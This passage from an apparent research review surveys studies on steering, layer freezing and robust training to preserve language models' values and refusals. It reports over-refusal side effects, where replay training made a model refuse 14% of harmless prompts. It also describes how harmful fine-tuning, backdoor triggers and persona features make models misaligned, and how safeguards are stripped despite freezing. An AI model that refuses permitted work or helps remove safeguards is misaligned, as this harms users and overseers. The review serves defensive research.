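where h is the residual stream at layer ℓ, averaged over the tokens of an answer. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector is (2, 0). Steering with it means adding a multiple of it to the stream, or subtracting one to suppress the trait.

Each layer has its own vector, and some work better than others. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steers at layer 16 or 20 of OLMo-3-7B because earlier work found middle-to-late layers most effective. But one layer isn't always enough. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) keeps a model's activations from drifting too far from its usual assistant character, and this method had useful effects only when applied to several layers at once.

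Persona vectors can also limit what fine-tuning teaches. In preventative steering, developers add a trait's vector while fine-tuning on data that would otherwise instill the trait, and remove the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning builds less of it into the weights. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this at one layer in each of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. General knowledge hardly suffered, with MMLU scores varying by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths.

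The effect on behavior was less precise. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering against hallucination left the hallucination score at 94.6% but reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 61% to 22%. Steering against flattery reduced the flattery score to 27.9% but slightly raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded, from 8.2% to 11.9%. An intervention at one depth can therefore leave knowledge intact but cause an unintended change in disposition.

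Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the activity of only GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features, few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one to see which affected its behavior. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction to the model's activity made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, which is a much weaker check on ability than a test of knowledge or mathematics.

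Similar features exist in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four of them and produced misalignment rates up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the view that the bad character comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning makes it more active.

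A disposition that can be controlled from one layer may still depend on others. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice and penalised any strengthening of a few selected features at layer 20. Misalignment on other subjects fell by 93%, while the model still learned to give the bad advice almost as well as it did without the penalty. With much longer training the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers.

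### Does the same hold for good values?

Narrow training can also improve a model's conduct more broadly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. These included tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks.

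In related runs with conversations from many fields, the improvement depended on the reward, since rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations did not help significantly. The model trained for good traits matched or beat the ordinary model in science, mathematics and coding. It refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model, but it still did better when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

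Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, used SFT to train Mistral-7B on 500 examples about either harassment or illegal acts, mixed with 500 helpful answers. The model became safer in other categories, including ones they had filtered out of the training data. They wrote the safety examples from four ethical outlooks, and each model took on the outlook behind its examples. A model trained on consequentialist answers, for instance, came to agree more with consequentialist statements than with rule-based ones.

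These studies used training data on a narrow subject, whereas the single-adapter experiments limited training to one part of the network. Zhu and colleagues trained a one-layer DPO adapter on ordinary preferences but didn't test whether it changed the model's dispositions. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to train one layer on good conduct in one field and test the model's conduct in others.

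Training one layer might change dispositions broadly because pretraining text contains honest and careful characters as well as villains, and a small change could make one of them more active. But the model must already represent that character. Del Pinal and colleagues found that some ethical outlooks carried over to new situations better than others, and suggest that an outlook may carry over poorly if it was weakly represented in pretraining. A developer who wants an unusual balance between privacy and candour, for example, may find no existing character that has it. The frozen layers would then contain no suitable character to activate, and changing activations along one direction might not be enough.

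### Does quick reversal show that the old disposition remained?

Brief fine-tuning can nearly eliminate emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after its training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% within 35 steps, or about 120 examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. The model may have kept its original good disposition while its conduct changed only superficially, but these results don't establish that.

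Some of the speed may come from the data. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to reverse the misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the apparent speed disappeared.

Even a truly fast reversal, like the quick return of plot twists in the story-writing models, may show only that the model kept the ability to behave well. Some direct evidence suggests that it does. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), harmful fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering with an honesty direction taken from the original model raised it to 79.4%. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, but the score ended well above the original, so steering added honesty rather than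 uncovering the original amount.

A bad disposition can also persist after retraining seems to have removed it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, as in the coding data, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

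Here too, a comparison model that never had the old disposition would help, and Wang and colleagues have one that comes close. After SFT on bad advice, their version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. If the ordinary version then recovered faster under the same corrective training, some effect of its earlier safety training must have survived the SFT.

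## Does freezing layers keep trained values in place during later training?

So far, the aim has been to keep a model's abilities while changing its values. When developers train an already aligned model on something else, such as mathematics, the aim is to keep its values. If certain layers carry those values, freezing those layers during the later training should preserve them.

Nearly all the evidence concerns refusal of harmful requests. Refusal is easy to measure, and later training can damage it even when the new data contain nothing harmful. As before, a good test of freezing must check whether the model still learns the new task and whether freezing the same number of other layers works less well.

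### Consolidation methods on an aligned model

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested EWC and five other methods against this kind of forgetting. They first used SFT to teach Llama 2-7B to refuse harmful requests, with 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones that look harmful. Then they trained it on school mathematics, judging film reviews or writing code.

EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the safety training. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the last layer's vectors for the new task's texts close to their old values. MagMax merges the models from the two stages, keeping the larger change to each weight.

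The other three methods use a small store of refusal examples, equal to 5% of the new data. Dark Experience Replay (DER) trains the model to reproduce its old output scores on these examples. Refresh also replays them, but adds a small unlearning step before each update. A-GEM removes any part of an update that would raise the loss on the stored examples, much as OGPSA does.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over three test sets, and the score on the new task.

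| Method | Unsafe after math | Math score | Unsafe after reviews | Reviews score | Unsafe after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
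| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

EWC preserved refusal worst of the six methods after training on mathematics and second worst after code, though it tied for third after film reviews. The model also learned the least about code with EWC. Changing the strength of the penalty probably wouldn't fix this, since the model should forget more with a weaker penalty and learn even less with a stronger one. The three methods that used old examples did much better, which fits McClelland and colleagues' finding that mixing old facts with new ones protects the old ones.

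Replay also preserved safety best when some of the new data were harmful. When 10% of the mathematics data were harmful, the unsafe share was 76.7% after ordinary training, 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER. With 30% harmful data, DER's unsafe share was still only 4.8%. With LwF, the unsafe share rose from 2.7% with 10% harmful data to 55.6% with 20%. The 2.7% is doubtful because five of LwF's six main scores with 10% harmful data are identical to its scores with no harmful data.

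Some of DER's advantage seems to come from making the model more cautious in general. After the mathematics training in which a tenth of the data was harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 1.3% for the model given ordinary training. The study shows that developers can preserve trained refusals, but it didn't compare layers, so it doesn't show where in the network refusal is located.

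### The safety layers

The best-known claim about which layers matter for safety comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that a few neighbouring layers in the middle of a network are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones, and that freezing these layers during later training largely preserves a model's safety.

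Baek's slides on the paper describe how the researchers found the layers. At every layer, they measured the similarity between the vectors of two normal prompts, and between those of a normal and a malicious prompt. In aligned models, the two similarities began to differ clearly in the middle layers, and alignment seemed to produce this gap. To find where this band of layers began and ended, they scaled the weights of candidate layers and counted how often the model refused harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process. The band was layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which both have 32 layers.

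In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) chose layers without using safety data. They compared each layer's activity on ordinary prompts with that of its neighbours, and called the least similar layers critical. They then trained three models to give harmful answers whenever a hidden trigger phrase appeared. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating.

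| Frozen layers | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful training | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| None | 35.0% | 22.0% | 74.3% |
| Five least critical | 17.7% | 12.7% | 51.7% |
| Five most critical | 9.0% | 2.2% | 42.7% |

Freezing the critical layers worked best in all three models. But freezing the five least critical layers gave 47% to 72% of that benefit, which means much of the benefit didn't depend on which five layers were frozen.

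The critical layers are also the ones that learn new tasks fastest. When Liu and colleagues trained only those five layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data, the loss fell almost as quickly as with full training, and faster than when they trained only the five least critical layers. Freezing the critical layers may therefore protect refusal by slowing all learning. To rule this out, researchers would need to check how well models with these layers frozen learn a harmless task.

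In Llama-2-7B-Chat, activity changed most between layers 8 and 14, nearly the same range as the safety layers Li and colleagues found in that model. Those layers may matter for safety partly because the network does so much of its processing there.

### Damage above the frozen layers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether freezing layers preserves refusal during training meant to remove it. They trained six aligned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples, which cut refusals from over 90% of harmful requests to 6% or less. Then they copied the original model's activity into the damaged one, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying at layer 15 or any later layer (counting from zero) restored most refusals, so the damage appeared to be in the lower half of the network.

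They next froze every layer up to layer 17 and repeated the harmful training on the layers above. Refusal again fell almost to zero, but copying the original activity now restored it only from layer 27 or 28, so the same training had removed refusal by changing different layers. Freezing also failed to preserve refusal in the other five models.

Freezing the layer bands that Li and colleagues had published did no better. Across their four models, refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%, and Lee and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from the result of freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Lee and colleagues say the original tests used ordinary or backdoored data, although Baek's slides also list harmful data.

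Training only the four lowest layers removed most refusals in all six models, and training only the four highest did so in five. If refusal strength were the product of an early weight and a late one, training could bring it to zero by changing either weight, so freezing only one wouldn't protect it.

Freezing helped when there were only a few harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused, as a range over three training runs. Some ranges cover fewer runs because they leave out those where the harmful training failed to take effect. In each model, the researchers froze either the layers from the bottom up to the depth where copied activity restored refusal, or the same number of layers at the top.

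| Model and harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B, 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B, 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |

Both frozen versions had the same number of layers frozen, so depth clearly matters here. But the experiment compared large lower and upper parts of the network, so it doesn't identify a narrow band of layers. When 5% of Llama's training data were harmful, freezing the lower layers kept refusal rates at 74% to 92%, and the model still learned its new task. At 15%, refusal rates fell to between 8% and 14%. Freezing could therefore help a company whose data accidentally include a few harmful examples, but it wouldn't stop a user who wants to remove the model's safeguards.

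Even with 100 harmful examples, freezing the lower layers preserved some caution that the refusal score missed, because the score counts only answers with standard refusal phrases. The share of answers that lacked these phrases but were still judged safe by a safety classifier rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

The damaged models could also still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Given one of each, a probe trained on the original model gave the harmful prompt the higher score at least 75% of the time. Similar probes reached 91% to 94% in three base models without alignment training, compared with 95% to 98% in the aligned versions. Alignment therefore seems more likely to link refusal to an existing ability to recognise harm than to create that ability. Harmful training then seems to break the link, as in the disconnected version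 of the flattery example.

### Protecting directions with Fisher information

In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) protect directions in the weights instead of layers. Their method splits each adapter's change into an "alignment-critical" part, which lies along the directions with the highest Fisher values, and a remainder. It penalises the alignment-critical part in proportion to its Fisher values and restrains the remainder separately. A further penalty reduces overlap between the two parts.

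On one Llama 3 model, the method reduced the loss of safe behaviour by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with little effect on performance on the new tasks. But it isn't clear that Fisher values were the right measure to use. Das and colleagues define them using the "task loss", which suggests that the values measure importance to the new task, whereas EWC measures importance to the old one. They do, however, report that changes along the high-Fisher directions reduced refusals.

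Das and colleagues' safety test pairs harmful one-line requests with exam-style questions, such as who discovered penicillin. The two kinds are so easy to tell apart that the test would miss many unnecessary refusals. Das and colleagues warn that refusal and toxicity scores are only proxies, and that a model can score well on them and still be misaligned.

They place the alignment-critical changes in layers 25 to 30 of a 30-layer model, far above the safety layers. Both results could be right if middle layers detect a harmful request and late layers use that signal to produce a refusal. A single band of layers could also contain layers with opposite effects. *SLDR* (2026) distinguishes layers that increase refusal when strengthened from layers that reduce it, which earlier methods for finding safety layers didn't do explicitly.

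### Refusal and other values

Refusal may be easier to locate than most values. To refuse, a model has to recognise a kind of request and begin its answer with a few standard words. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that found a single direction in the residual stream controlling whether models refuse. Honesty can affect any sentence on any subject, and care for a user may require judging what that person needs. These values probably depend on more of the network, but the freezing experiments didn't test them.

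Freezing a band of layers could preserve refusal perfectly even if the model's values aren't stored there. Refusal might survive because the model needs those layers to learn the new behaviour, or because they supply a signal that refusal uses and honesty doesn't. *Helpfulness Hurts* found that later training in helpfulness weakened a model's compassion for animals. For a broader test, researchers could repeat that training with different layers frozen and measure honesty and refusal as well as compassion.

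### Training the first model to withstand later changes

Freezing layers works only if whoever trains the model next agrees to freeze them. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the original reinforcement learning so that its results survive ordinary fine-tuning without freezing any layers. The method maximises the lowest average reward of any model within a set KL divergence of the one being trained, and keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

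The worst nearby model gives each answer a probability proportional to π(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y)/λ). This has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO, but with the sign of the reward reversed. It leads to a simple training objective, in which the average reward for a prompt is replaced by

−λ · ln( average of exp(−r/λ) )

A small λ gives more weight to bad answers, while a very large λ makes the score nearly equal to the average reward. Suppose one model always gets a reward of 1, and another gets 0 half the time and 2.4 the other half. The second has the higher average, 1.2, but with λ = 1 its score is only 0.61, compared with 1 for the first. Later training could easily make the second model's bad answers more common, while the first has none to amplify.

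Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model by training safety-trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics at several learning rates. Safety fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, and larger models lost less safety. Most runs stayed within a divergence of 0.3 per token, which the researchers took as the main range to protect. Within that range, their method preserved safety much better than standard reinforcement learning did, whether the later training was SFT or reinforcement learning. The method also protected mathematical ability. After further training on code, a model first trained on mathematics with this method had 22% higher accuracy on the MATH test than one first trained with the standard algorithm.

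The protection is built for a limited range of further training, and someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can train well past it. The method also estimates its objective from sampled answers, so it may miss harmful answers too rare to appear in the samples. But it can work with any behaviour that a reward measures reliably. With such a reward for honesty, developers could try to make honesty last without first finding the layers that produce it.
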